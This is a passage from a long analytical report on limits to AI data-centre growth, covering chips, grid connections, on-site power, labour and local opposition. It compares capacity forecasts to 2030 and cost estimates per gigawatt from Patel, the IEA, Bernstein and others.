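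The limit could rise if ASML's machines got faster or if chip designers ran more power through the same silicon. Patel leaves out faster machines to keep the calculation simple, although ASML has raised their speed considerably over the years. AI chips now draw about one watt per square millimetre, and Patel suggests that doubling that might give only 20% more performance. The same wafers would then supply chips for twice as many gigawatts of data centres, but the chips would do only slightly more computing. A wafer shortage therefore limits computing power more strictly than it limits gigawatts.

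### Grid connections

Patel's gigawatts are IT power, so the electricity supply has to be 20–30% larger. Most developers prefer to get it from the grid, but the wait for a connection can be longer than construction. *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports from the IEA's November outlook that a data centre takes two or three years to build and a high-voltage line or new substation takes roughly twice as long. A developer who starts both at the same time could therefore wait two or three years for power after the building is finished.

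The IEA expects 120 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity by the end of the decade, more than three-quarters of it for AI servers. Its satellite tracking found 93 large AI sites under construction. These will need around 50 gigawatts, about as much as Great Britain uses at its peak (also reported in Morales, 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*). In several major markets, announced data centres would draw more power than the entire local system's peak demand. Asianet Newsable reports that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grid can now support.

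ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had connection requests from large users, mostly data centres, for about 63 gigawatts in December 2024 and more than 230 gigawatts in January 2026. The highest demand ever recorded in the state is 85 gigawatts.

Much of that capacity will never exist, because developers can apply for a connection long before they have the money or customers to build. Queue size is therefore a poor measure of how much capacity the grid will delay. The IEA made a more useful estimate in 2025 by comparing the locations of planned data centres with local congestion and connection times. It found that grid constraints could delay around 20% of the capacity planned for construction by 2030.

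The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* says annual grid investment must rise by 50% by 2030 to keep up with demand from all users. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe warns that in many regions data centres are being built much faster than the grids needed to supply them, according to Global Issues' *AI datacentres pose growing threat to electricity systems worldwide* (2026).

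There may be room on existing grids, however. Utilities size the American grid for the hottest days of summer, and much of its capacity sits idle the rest of the year. Patel argues that batteries and rarely used backup plants could cover the few hours of peak demand and free about 200 gigawatts, or 20% of a grid of roughly one terawatt. He concedes that the regulation would be hard to arrange. The IEA supports a version of this idea, in which data centres are connected sooner if they agree to cut their demand when the grid is short of power.

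### Generating power on site

A developer who can't wait for the grid can install generators, usually gas turbines. Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens and Mitsubishi, make the large, efficient kind. Dwarkesh Patel recalled a SemiAnalysis estimate that the three could produce 60 gigawatts of turbines a year, only part of which would go to AI. Turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025. The newsletter article *The IEA Weighs in* reports that buyers now wait about five years for a turbine and two to three for a transformer. A turbine ordered in December 2026 would arrive around the end of 2031, after the last year in Amodei's series.

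Dylan Patel says developers can use less efficient machines. They can buy diesel-type engines, ship engines, fuel cells, solar panels with batteries, or turbines based on aircraft engines. The cloud company Nebius is already running ship engines at a data centre for Microsoft in New Jersey. SemiAnalysis tracks 16 manufacturers of gas-fired equipment, and Patel says their data-centre orders total hundreds of gigawatts. He expects about half of new data-centre capacity to have its own power supply by the end of the decade.

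The extra cost would deter almost no one. Patel estimates that an H100 costs its owner about $1.40 an hour to run over five years. Doubling the price of power would raise this by 7%, to about $1.50, which is still well below the $2.40 an hour that some AI labs have paid to rent one.

The IEA expects much less from on-site power. It estimates that on-site gas generation may supply data centres with 15–27 gigawatts by 2030. That is between an eighth and a quarter of the 120 gigawatts of new capacity in its November outlook, compared with Patel's half. Developers had proposed about 70 gigawatts of on-site capacity but had only 5.6 gigawatts under construction, according to *The IEA Weighs in*.

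A site that generates its own power also needs spare generators. The IEA calculates that developers have to build 30–70% more gas generation than the data centre needs, because the load is critical and can swing by more than half within a second. With a PUE of 1.3, a site with one gigawatt of IT power would need 1.7–2.2 gigawatts of generating capacity. The IEA doubts that generating power on site is faster than waiting for a grid connection when turbines are scarce.

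Patel and the IEA disagree partly because he counts orders while the IEA counts visible construction, and developers may order generators well before they clear the land. But if Patel is right, construction has to increase many times over in the next few years. The IEA's count dates from the first part of 2026, so a new one would show whether that increase has begun.

### Construction and labour

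Estimates of construction time also differ. Patel says a data centre takes less than a year to build and that Amazon has built them in as little as eight months. The IEA's estimate is two or three years, probably because it covers more of the project, such as preparing the site and fitting out a campus with many buildings.

Once the building is ready, technicians have to install the chips and get them working. Patel says some cloud companies take six months to do this, which uses up a tenth of a chip's life if it lasts five years. About 15% of Nvidia's Blackwell chips need attention after installation. Some only need plugging in again, but others have to go back to the manufacturer.

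Labour is a more serious problem. Dwarkesh Patel said in the same interview that about 5,000 people were working at the peak on the 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene. At that ratio, 100 gigawatts under construction at once would occupy more than 400,000 workers, and the United States has around 800,000 electricians. Not all of the workers would be electricians, but the sites would compete for electricians with everyone else who needs them.

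Dylan Patel agrees that labour is a huge constraint and expects electricians' wages to double or triple. He thinks developers will manage by moving work into factories. Today workers on the site wire up each rack and connect its cooling. In future, a factory in Asia could ship a whole row of servers on one frame, with the power, networking and cooling already attached. Companies working on this include Google, Meta and Crusoe, which is building the Abilene site.

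### Moratoria and local opposition

State and local governments can stop a project even if it has chips, power and workers. In August 2026, Dylan Patel said New York was banning data centres, Texas had moratoria, and Ohio was trying to make developers pay the property tax of everyone within a certain radius. He said this in passing and did not separate laws in force from proposals, so his remarks are better evidence of the political mood than of each state's rules. He expected such measures to reduce the supply of computing capacity and raise its cost.

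His mention of Texas is the most striking, because earlier in the year he had recommended it as the place where developers could avoid red tape. He had also been confident that companies would always find somewhere to build in a country of 50 states.

Data Center Watch, which tracks disputes over data centers, found that opposition blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, those projects come to about 2.6 gigawatts. Some may still go ahead, and others may move to another county or state.

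They may also move abroad. Patel says data centres are going up faster in Australia, Malaysia, Indonesia and India. But data centres face local opposition outside the United States too. Residents of the Malaysian state of Johor, one of the world's largest data-centre hubs, protested in February over the industry's water use, as Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* (2026) reports. Elsewhere people object to higher electricity prices, land use and environmental damage.

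More than 70% of AI data centres are in America, so a few large states could slow growth in the world's total for a year or two by blocking projects, even if every project eventually found another site. Elon Musk has proposed avoiding this by putting data centres in orbit, where they would need no local permits. They would still need the same chips, and Patel thinks that testing, dismantling and launching the chips would delay their use by months.

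### Which limit binds?

Dylan Patel considers chips and memory the main limits and thinks the United States can find enough power. The summary of Morales's article for Tom's Hardware takes the opposite view: "The real bottleneck isn't AI chips, but power grids." That goes further than the IEA itself, which lists shortages of memory and packaging alongside grid delays.

The table gives the approximate time needed to expand each stage.

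| Stage | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre building | under 1 year, or 2–3 years | Patel; O'Sullivan |
| Memory factory | 2 years | Patel |
| Logic chip factory | 2–3 years | Patel |
| Transformer | 2–3 years | *The IEA Weighs in* |
| Gas turbine | about 5 years | *The IEA Weighs in* |
| High-voltage line or substation | roughly 4–6 years | O'Sullivan |

In the table, turbines and power lines take longer than chip factories, although Patel says the longest lead times are in semiconductors. A stronger argument for semiconductors as the limit is that they have fewer substitutes. A developer who can't get a turbine can buy a ship engine instead, but only one company supplies EUV machines. A wafer shortage also affects every site in the world, while a full grid in Virginia may only move a project to another state, because chips can go wherever there is power.

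Some evidence suggests that chips are a tighter limit than power. If power were the tighter limit, finished chips would be piling up in warehouses, whereas a chip shortage would leave powered buildings standing empty or filling up with second-choice hardware. According to Patel, Google has to install large numbers of Nvidia GPUs because it can't get enough of its own TPUs to fill its data centres.

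The price of old chips also suggests that new chips are hard to get, even for owners who already have power. An H100 does much less computing per watt than a new chip, so an owner who was short only of electricity would want to replace it with a new one. Yet some AI labs have signed contracts for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour, more than the $2 or so typical in 2024.

But Patel also says that CoreWeave, Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and Google have had data-centre delays, and that some companies delivered less capacity than promised. Both shortages can exist at once in different places.

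I think memory and leading-edge wafers will be the main limit worldwide through 2027, while the availability of power will determine where the chips go and how long it takes to put them to use.

After that, the limit depends largely on whether on-site generation grows as Patel expects. If it reaches only the IEA's 15–27 gigawatts by 2030, power could limit additions before EUV machines do.

So far, grid delays have not stopped rapid growth. The IEA found that the capacity of large AI sites had more than tripled in 18 months, a rate of a little more than doubling each year.

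### Will high returns widen the slowest stage?

Chipmaking equipment is in short supply even though it costs little compared with the data centres that depend on it. The 3.5 EUV machines needed to make chips for one gigawatt a year cost about $1.2 billion, while a one-gigawatt data centre costs around $50 billion by Dylan Patel's estimate.

In August, Dwarkesh Patel used this gap to argue that the limit can't last. He estimated that spending $6 billion on a chip factory, including machines and clean rooms, yields enough chips for one new gigawatt every year, and he assumed that each gigawatt earns $100 billion a year in AI revenue. Over five years, the chips would provide 15 gigawatt-years (five from the first gigawatt, four from the second and so on) and earn $1.5 trillion. Even if half of that went to the rest of the supply chain, he calculated, the return would be more than 100 to 1. With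 so much money available, he found it hard to believe that nobody would pay for more mirrors for ASML's machines.

His revenue figure is generous. Dylan Patel said earlier in the same conversation that Anthropic's revenue had reached as much as $50 billion per gigawatt. Using that figure halves the return to about 60 to 1, which is still very high.

Dylan Patel agrees that the money will eventually expand supply, but he thinks news of the demand is slow to reach suppliers. An AI lab knows how much computing it wants, its chip supplier plans for somewhat less, and companies further down the supply chain plan for even less. Many of them remember earlier booms that ended in losses. ASML has also raised its prices only as much as its machines have improved, so little of the profit from AI reaches it or its suppliers.

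Memory is an example of how long supply can take to catch up with demand. Patel says the extra demand for memory was foreseeable in 2024, but prices took about a year to respond, manufacturers needed another three to six months to start building factories, and the factories take two years to build. *The IEA Weighs in* likewise describes equipment manufacturers as cautious, expanding existing factories modestly and building few new ones.

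More money can't remove all of the delay. An EUV machine depends on more than ten thousand suppliers, and Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at the German optics company Carl Zeiss work on its mirrors. ASML assembles each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and reassembles it, which takes many months.

The opposing argument seems partly right. Micron has bought an existing factory in Taiwan to get memory capacity sooner, and SK hynix and Samsung are increasing output at their existing sites. Memory makers also plan to stack DRAM cells vertically by the end of the decade or soon after, which would produce far more bits per EUV pass. Carl Zeiss has also changed its plans. According to Dylan Patel, early in 2026 it didn't think it would need to make enough mirrors for 100 machines a year, but by August it did.

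That change only brought Zeiss up to the number Patel was already using, and his estimate for 2030 is still about 100 machines. He accepts that giving Zeiss $10 billion to expand would change the estimate if every other company in the supply chain got similar funding. He doesn't expect this to happen before 2029, partly because capital is short. If the money came in 2029, the extra machines would arrive too late to help with Amodei's 300 gigawatts.

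## Projections of capacity to 2030

Forecasts of AI capacity for 2030 differ by hundreds of gigawatts, mostly because forecasters use different methods. Amodei extrapolates from a growth rate. Others start from how many chips factories can produce, add up announced construction projects, or estimate how much electricity data centres will use.

### Extending a growth rate

The simplest method takes the capacity in a known year and multiplies it by the same ratio for every year ahead:

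*capacity after n years = capacity today × (growth ratio)ⁿ*

Extrapolating at a constant growth rate needs little data and works as long as the causes of the growth persist, but a modest error in the annual growth rate compounds into a huge one. The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 need about 30 gigawatts of facility power. If that total doubles every year, it reaches 480 gigawatts by the end of 2029. It reaches about 1,000 gigawatts at 2.4-fold growth, the rate from September 2024 to December 2025, and 2,430 gigawatts at Amodei's threefold growth, which is more than twice the size of the American grid.

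Amodei gets only 300 gigawatts because he starts from 10–15 gigawatts in 2026, well below what the industry already had. His high growth rate partly offsets this low starting point.

He doesn't think tripling can last. Later in the same interview, he told Dwarkesh Patel that AI might raise economic growth to 10–20% a year, and that if computing became most of what the economy produced, the size of the economy would limit how much computing could grow. He gave no date for the slowdown, and his series, which runs to 2029, doesn't show one. Epoch AI doesn't consider rapid growth guaranteed even after 2026, since spending on AI data centres is already close to 1% of gross world product.

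### Modelling the supply chain

A supply-chain model estimates how many chips factories will make and how many buildings developers will finish each year, and uses whichever allows fewer gigawatts. Based on this kind of work, Dylan Patel expected in August 2026 that the world would add 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027, about 70 in 2028 and 90–100 in 2029. He called 80 gigawatts the upper bound for 2028.

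Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, tracks more than 5,000 data centres in its *Datacenter Industry Model*, using property records, satellite images and public-records requests, and measures their capacity in IT power. In *US Grid Constraints*, Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) forecast in June that American additions would rise from 21 gigawatts in 2026 to 84 in 2030. If the United States keeps the 70% share of new capacity that Patel attributes to it today, 84 gigawatts there would mean 120 worldwide, which would continue the growth he projects for another year.

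Patel's projected additions grow by 67% in 2027, 40% in 2028 and roughly 36% in 2029. The percentage falls because additions rise by a similar amount each year, about 20–30 gigawatts. One reason for this steady increase is the supply of EUV machines. If every machine ASML expects to build were used for AI chips, the limit on additions would rise by 20 gigawatts in 2026 and nearly 30 in 2030.

This method tends to fail when suppliers change their plans. A forecaster can see the factories under construction today, but high prices may lead companies to build more, or a fall in demand may lead them to cancel some. SemiAnalysis seems to have raised its 2027 forecast already. After the investor Brad Gerstner called its figure of 43 gigawatts too aggressive and guessed 25, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues responded in October with a headline figure of 50.

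SemiAnalysis has strong evidence against Gerstner's estimate of 25 gigawatts worldwide, as far as buildings go. It identified 40 campuses where construction was well advanced, with more than 24 gigawatts due in 2027. Most were over half finished and already had cooling and electrical equipment in place. Those sites alone nearly match Gerstner's total, and SemiAnalysis counts 60 gigawatts under construction altogether. But finished buildings still need chips, and memory production may support only about 28.5 gigawatts of IT power a year through 2027. Gerstner's figure is therefore more plausible as a guess about working AI capacity, and SemiAnalysis itself warns that the shortage could move to chips.

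### Amodei's path against Patel's

If Amodei meant annual additions, his figures are lower than Patel's in 2026 (10–15 gigawatts against 30) and 2027 (30–40 against 50), but higher in 2028 (100 against 70). Their totals for the three years are close, at 140–155 gigawatts for Amodei and 150 for Patel. The gap is much larger in 2029, when Amodei has 300 gigawatts and Patel has at most 100.

If Amodei meant all the capacity in operation, his last figure is close to Patel's. Patel agreed in August that the world would have more than 200 gigawatts by the end of 2028, and adding his 90–100 for 2029 brings the total to about 300. Epoch AI's chip count implies about 23 gigawatts of IT power at the end of 2025, and adding Patel's yearly additions to that gives 263–273 gigawatts by the end of 2029. If Amodei meant only the capacity added that year, his last figure is about three times Patel's.

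The gap in 2026 is harder to explain, because half of that year's capacity was already visible on the ground when Amodei spoke. SemiAnalysis uses IT power, so if Amodei was using facility power, his 10–15 gigawatts would be only 8–12 on Patel's measure, and the gap would widen. The gap would narrow if he was counting only the power of the chips, since 10–15 gigawatts of chips need 17–26 gigawatts of IT power. But his price of $10–15 billion per gigawatt matches the rent for a gigawatt of IT power, and a gigawatt of chip power would cost much more.

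The six months between the two interviews can't explain much either. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026) reports that over the six months to June, SemiAnalysis' forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 moved by about 1% for sites that hyperscalers build themselves and by less than 5% for colocation, where a developer leases space to tenants.

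Patel's 30 gigawatts may include some capacity for ordinary cloud servers. The figure probably comes from the data-centre model, because 70% of it is exactly the 21 gigawatts that his colleagues forecast for the United States, and that model focuses on AI but covers colocation and hyperscale sites in general. Chip sales point to a lower figure for AI alone. In 2025 manufacturers were selling chips at a rate of about 11 gigawatts of IT power a year, and growth of 1.7- to 1.9-fold gives 19–21 gigawatts in 2026.

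Differences in scope could therefore explain about 10 of the 15–20 gigawatts between the estimates. Amodei's estimate seems too low by the remaining 5–10 gigawatts, unless his figures describe the labs rather than the industry.

### Counting announced projects

Another way to forecast capacity is to add up what developers have announced, sort it by opening date and subtract the projects that look unlikely. The raw totals are very large. Wood Mackenzie's *US data centre developers prioritise existing project pipelines* counts 331 gigawatts of disclosed capacity in the United States alone. Rystad Energy's *The $750 billion buildout* (2026) gives 262 gigawatts of announced capacity. Construction Owners' *PowerStack newsletter highlights data center delays* cites a count of about 190 gigawatts worldwide by the data firm Sightline Climate. Wood Mackenzie's US total can exceed Sightline's worldwide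 total because each firm has its own rule for what to include. Sightline includes only sites above 50 megawatts announced since 2024.

Analysts discount these totals heavily. Rystad expects less than half of its 262 gigawatts to be built, or under 131 gigawatts. Wood Mackenzie finds that 43% of the American capacity, about 142 gigawatts, is under active development. It also finds that the 53% of projects past the permitting stage hold only 32% of the capacity, so larger projects tend to be less advanced.

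Counts of sites under construction are more useful. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, found 23.1 gigawatts of IT capacity under construction at 831 sites at the end of September 2025, including 15.9 gigawatts in the United States (Arnold, 2026, *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*). SemiAnalysis' figure for a year later, 60 gigawatts, is 2.6 times as much, though the two firms may not count the same things.

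Project counts can understate the capacity added in any single year. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that Sightline found nearly 6 gigawatts came online in 2025. The AI chips sold that year needed about 16 gigawatts of facility power. Even allowing for a few months' lag, many of those chips must have gone into smaller sites, older buildings or projects that Sightline doesn't track.

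Sightline's forecast for 2026 probably has the same gap. The firm found 16 gigawatts due to open that year, but only 5 were under construction in February. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026) reports that Sightline expected 30–50% of the capacity to arrive late, which leaves 8–11 gigawatts on time. Delays in 2025 give this estimate some support. Of 110 projects due that year, 26% ran late and developers quietly changed the dates of another 10%, according to Semafor.

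Knuhtsen and colleagues object that two hyperscalers alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction in the United States. They argue that Sightline's list is full of speculative projects by newcomers, whose delays are weak evidence about the industry. One example is Data City, a 5-gigawatt campus announced with 300 megawatts due in 2026, where satellite images show no work on the site. In Texas, requests for grid connections had reached 410 gigawatts by April, and Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 of those as phantom demand.

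Serious projects also fall behind schedule. The developer of Nebius' New Jersey site promised 100 megawatts by the end of 2025 but had about 25 running in mid-December. Oracle told investors in June that a campus in New Mexico would be delivered to its customer in the first half of 2027. SemiAnalysis now expects delivery in 2029, because the state refused to let the site's gas pipeline cross state land and federal regulators opened a full review.

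SemiAnalysis is right on its main point, that a list of announcements overstates capacity several years ahead, when most projects exist only on paper, and understates capacity in the coming year, when experienced companies are doing much of the construction and may not have announced it. However, SemiAnalysis sells a rival data set, so it has an interest in this argument. It also cites as a success its prediction that CoreWeave would have 1.7 gigawatts of active power at the end of 2026, but in June the prediction had only been shown to match the company's own guidance.

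SpaceX, which owns the Colossus sites, now has the largest single target. Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel (2026) report in *Elon Is Doing It Again* that the company raised its goal for 2027 from 10 gigawatts to about 13. They had found more than 9 gigawatts of possible capacity, but only 3.6 under construction. Thirteen gigawatts would be a quarter of the capacity SemiAnalysis expects the world to add in 2027.

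### Modelling electricity demand

Energy agencies and consultancies forecast electricity demand from data centres as one source among many. They estimate how many servers are in use, how much power each draws and how busy each is, then add cooling and other overhead. Their forecasts usually cover every kind of data centre, and many are in terawatt-hours.

The IEA projected in April 2026 that data centres would use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. In its November outlook, the agency projected 1,000 terawatt-hours, as Asianet Newsable reported, and attributed about three-quarters of the increase to AI facilities.

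Gartner (2026) forecasts both capacity and energy use, which makes it possible to convert between them. It gives 104 gigawatts and 447 terawatt-hours for 2025, and 132 gigawatts and 565 terawatt-hours for 2026. In both years the average draw is 49% of capacity. At that ratio, the IEA's 1,000 terawatt-hours correspond to about 233 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds. For 2030 Gartner expects 290 gigawatts, and Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware* gives the matching energy use as more than 1,200 terawatt-hours.

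Consultancies arrive at similar totals. In its "continued momentum" scenario, McKinsey's *Data center demands* projects that the capacity of all data centres will grow from 82 gigawatts in 2025 to 219 in 2030, and AI capacity from 44 gigawatts to about 154. The property firm JLL's *Data center outlook* projects a slightly lower total. It forecasts nearly 100 gigawatts of new data centres between 2026 and 2030, which would double global capacity, with AI making up perhaps half of all workloads by 2030.

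These forecasts are hard to reconcile with Patel's. He expects 150 gigawatts of IT power in three years, 50% more than JLL expects in five. Amodei's forecast differs even more. If 300 gigawatts of AI capacity were running in 2029 at 60–80% of full load, they would use about 1,600–2,100 terawatt-hours a year, up to twice what the IEA expects all data centres to use in 2030. BloombergNEF's *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (2026) puts demand from all data centres at 2,354 terawatt-hours, but not until 2035.

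The lower forecasts leave almost no room for growth in annual additions. McKinsey's scenario adds 110 gigawatts of AI capacity over five years, or 22 a year. The IEA's November outlook includes 120 gigawatts of new capacity, or 24 a year if that covers 2026 to 2030. Judging by chip sales, the industry is probably adding 27–30 gigawatts of facility power for AI in 2026. Even without any growth, that pace would add around 150 gigawatts by the end of 2030.

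The IEA and McKinsey projections will be right only if annual additions level off almost immediately and then fall. That could happen, and the IEA says its outlook is sensitive to market sentiment and financing. But it would be a sharp change, since annual additions have been growing by 70–90% a year.

The table lists the main projections. Only the Amodei and Patel rows and McKinsey's second figure are meant to describe AI capacity alone.

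| Forecast | Year | Figure | Definition | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 2029 | 300 GW | AI capacity; running or added, IT or facility not stated | Growth rate |
| Patel | 2029 | 90–100 GW | Added in the year, IT power | Supply chain |
| Ontiveros and colleagues | 2030 | 84 GW | Added in the year, US data centres | Supply chain |
| Rystad Energy | Not given | Under 131 GW | Announced capacity likely to materialise | Project count |
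| IEA, November 2026 | 2030 | 1,000 TWh | Energy used by all data centres | Electricity demand |
| Gartner | 2030 | 290 GW | Power demand of all data centres | Electricity demand |
| McKinsey | 2030 | 219 GW, of which AI about 154 | Total capacity | Demand scenario |
| JLL | 2026–2030 | Nearly 100 GW | Added over five years, all data centres | Market outlook |

### How earlier forecasts turned out

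Three well-known forecasts from 2024 and 2025 extended growth rates, and enough time has passed to check their first years.

In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the largest training cluster in 2026 would need about 1 gigawatt and hold the equivalent of a million H100s. Both forecasts were close. Colossus 2 now has 1.25 gigawatts of IT power, and the largest site had 760,000 H100-equivalents in late May. He also predicted total AI investment of about $500 billion in 2026, roughly half of what Patel and Epoch AI now estimate.

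But Aschenbrenner was describing clusters for training a single model, and no lab seems to use a whole gigawatt that way. Patel says the initial training of Anthropic's Mythos model used less than 200 megawatts for about two months. Most of a lab's computing goes to experiments and to serving customers. Aschenbrenner's next step was a 10-gigawatt cluster in 2028. If the capacity of the largest single site keeps doubling every ten months, it will be about 7 gigawatts at the end of that year.

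*AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth*, a January 2025 study by Pilz, Mahmood and Heim for the research institute RAND, extrapolated the supply of AI chips and calculated that AI data centres could need 10 more gigawatts in 2025, 68 in total by 2027 and 327 by 2030. Running capacity rose by about 14 gigawatts in 2025 if chips take one quarter to deploy. The total was probably around 44 gigawatts in late 2026, so one more doubling would take it well past the 68 projected for 2027. The study also projected that training might require a gigawatt at one location by 2028, but sites of that size arrived two years earlier.

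In his April 2025 compute forecast for the *AI 2027* scenario, Romeo Dean projected that the world's AI computing capacity would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. His projection implies about 18 million at the end of 2025, compared with Epoch AI's count of 20 million sold and 12–16 million running. Growth since then has been 2.6-fold a year, faster than Dean assumed. The scenario itself projected 6 gigawatts for its fictional leading lab and 38 gigawatts for the world in 2026, both near current estimates.

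All three projections were about right or too low, which supports extrapolation at least over a year or two, when manufacturers have already ordered the equipment and started the buildings. It is weaker evidence for extrapolating to 2029. None of the three assumed that the industry's gigawatts would triple every year, and their boldest figures, including Aschenbrenner's 100-gigawatt cluster in 2030, can't be checked for years.

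### The share going to OpenAI and Anthropic

Patel estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic are taking about 30% of the capacity added in 2026. That is about 9 of the 30 gigawatts, and would raise their combined capacity from a little under 4 gigawatts in January to between 12 and 13 in December. This fits his statement that each will finish the year above 5 gigawatts, and the outside forecasts of 5–6 gigawatts each that Epoch AI cites. Patel counts the machines Amazon uses to serve Anthropic's models as Anthropic's, so his totals are somewhat broader than the labs' own.

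Based on signed contracts, he expects the two labs to take 40–50% of new capacity in 2027. At 45% they would add 22.5 gigawatts and end the year with about 35, or 17 each. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is lower, at "low double-digit" gigawatts, for which Epoch AI uses 12 as an illustrative figure.

Dwarkesh Patel asked what would happen if each lab kept tripling its capacity. The two labs would then have 54 gigawatts each at the end of 2028, or more than 100 together. Dylan Patel thought this would be difficult, since they would have to take 70–80% of that year's additions and outbid everyone else for them. Even 80% of the 70 gigawatts he expects to be added that year is only 56, which would bring the two labs to 91. To pass 100, they would need more than 90% of the 70 gigawatts, or the world would have to add more than he expects.

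If they took 50% of additions in 2028 and 2029, they would reach about 115–120 gigawatts by the end of 2029. Their capacity would double in 2028 and grow about 1.7-fold in 2029, well short of tripling in either year.

### China's share

In 2022 China was adding 30–35% of the world's new computing capacity and the United States 45–50%, according to Patel. China's share has since fallen below 10%, which he attributes mainly to American export controls and partly to American investors being more willing to finance startups. Individual Chinese sites are also small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Patel estimates that most leading Chinese labs have 100–200 megawatts each and that ByteDance has well above that.

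He expects China to have at most 30 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2028. New chip and memory factories should begin to matter that year, and he thinks domestic chips could supply 5–10 gigawatts of new capacity.

Asked by Dwarkesh Patel whether China could add 50 gigawatts in 2029, he called it "completely reasonable", with some of the chips coming from abroad. But 50 gigawatts would be at least half of the 90–100 he had just forecast for the whole world. Either his world total is too low or he considers 50 gigawatts in China possible but doesn't expect it. He also said that 50 gigawatts of mostly domestic chips might do only as much computing as 20 gigawatts of American ones.

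## What one gigawatt costs to build

Each gigawatt in these forecasts requires spending on chips, buildings and power equipment. In October 2026, the brokerage Bernstein estimated that cost at $39.5 billion for a site full of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, according to 东方财富网's *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026), a Chinese summary of its research. Vera is the CPU in these systems, and Rubin is the GPU.

Bernstein starts from one gigawatt of facility power and a PUE of 1.15, which leaves 870 megawatts of IT power. It assigns 90% of that, or 783 megawatts, to the AI racks. A Rubin rack with 72 GPUs draws about 220 kilowatts, so the site has power for 3,557 racks. At $7.52 million each, they cost $26.8 billion. The land, the buildings and the equipment outside the racks cost another $12.7 billion.

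The table multiplies Bernstein's figures for one rack by 3,557 and adds its figures for the rest of the site.

| Part | Cost per GW of facility power | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | $14.1 billion | 36% |
| Memory and storage | $6.4 billion | 16% |
| Networking | $4.2 billion | 11% |
| CPUs and other parts of the rack | $2.1 billion | 5% |
| Land and buildings | $4.5 billion | 11% |
| Electrical equipment | $3.2 billion | 8% |
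| Cooling plant | $1.8 billion | 5% |
| Other mechanical and electrical equipment | $3.2 billion | 8% |

The racks make up about two-thirds of the total, the same share Van Nieuwerburgh gives for IT equipment. GPUs are by far the largest item, at $55,000 each before the cost of their memory. About half of the networking spending is for links between GPUs inside a rack, and most of the rest is for links between racks.

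Bernstein's 2025 estimate, reported by Investing.com in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), doesn't list the grid connection separately. The nearest item is transformers, which account for about 5% of the $35 billion total, or $1.8 billion, compared with 6% for generators and turbines and 4% for backup batteries and similar equipment. Some of the transformers are in the substation that connects the site to the grid and others are spread around the data centre, so the connection itself probably costs less than 5% of the total, unless the developer also has to pay for a new transmission line.

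### Why published totals range from $30 billion to $80 billion

In autumn 2025, Bernstein estimated a cost of $35 billion per gigawatt of facility power, and Epoch AI estimated $30 billion. In June 2026 Young Liu, chairman of the server manufacturer Foxconn, gave $47 billion for a gigawatt of Vera Rubin, as Mujtaba reported in *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said $50–60 billion on NVIDIA's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* in August 2025 and $60 billion on its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* in August 2026. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, gave the highest estimate, $80 billion, in a podcast that Fortune covered in December 2025.

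Foxconn's figure of $47 billion per gigawatt and Bernstein's June estimate should count as one estimate. Foxconn's chairman, Liu, spoke of 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each. In *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*, 卜 reported that Bernstein had published the same numbers on 8 June, along with $15 billion for the rest of the site and a total of $47.3 billion. Liu was citing data when he gave the figures, according to 董 in *鸿海董事长：每1GW Vera Rubin数据中心，资本开支高达470亿美元*. The estimate is also out of date, since Bernstein has replaced it with $39.5 billion.

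The table converts the totals to IT power where their definitions allow it.

| Estimate | Date | Published total per GW | Kind of gigawatt | Per GW of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, typical site | November 2025 | $44 billion | Server power | $38.6 billion |
| Bernstein, GB200 | Autumn 2025 | $35 billion | Facility power | $40.3 billion |
| Bernstein, GB200 | October 2026 | $36.5 billion | Facility power | $42.0 billion |
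| Bernstein, Rubin | October 2026 | $39.5 billion | Facility power | $45.4 billion |
| Bernstein and Foxconn, Rubin | June 2026 | $47.3 billion | Facility power | $54.4 billion |
| Huang, Rubin | August 2026 | $60 billion | Not stated | $60 billion or more |
| Krishna | December 2025 | $80 billion | Not stated | Unknown |

The two 2025 estimates nearly agree when both are expressed per gigawatt of IT power. Epoch AI's $44 billion is equivalent to $38.6 billion on that basis, and Bernstein's $35 billion becomes $40.3 billion when multiplied by a PUE of 1.15. Bernstein's estimate is therefore 4% higher, whereas Epoch AI's is 26% higher before the adjustment.

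That conversion assumes Bernstein was already counting facility power in 2025, and its rack prices suggest it was. Bernstein estimated that a GB200 rack cost $5.9 million, including a share of the building and plant, so $35 billion would pay for about 5,930 racks. If those racks used 78% of a one-gigawatt site's power, as in the October model, each would draw 132 kilowatts, which is realistic for that system.

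The two firms also disagree about the cost per gigawatt of facility power, $30 billion versus $35 billion, because they assume different overheads. Epoch AI typically assumes about 1.3 watts of facility power for each watt of IT power, so its estimate includes fewer computers per gigawatt.

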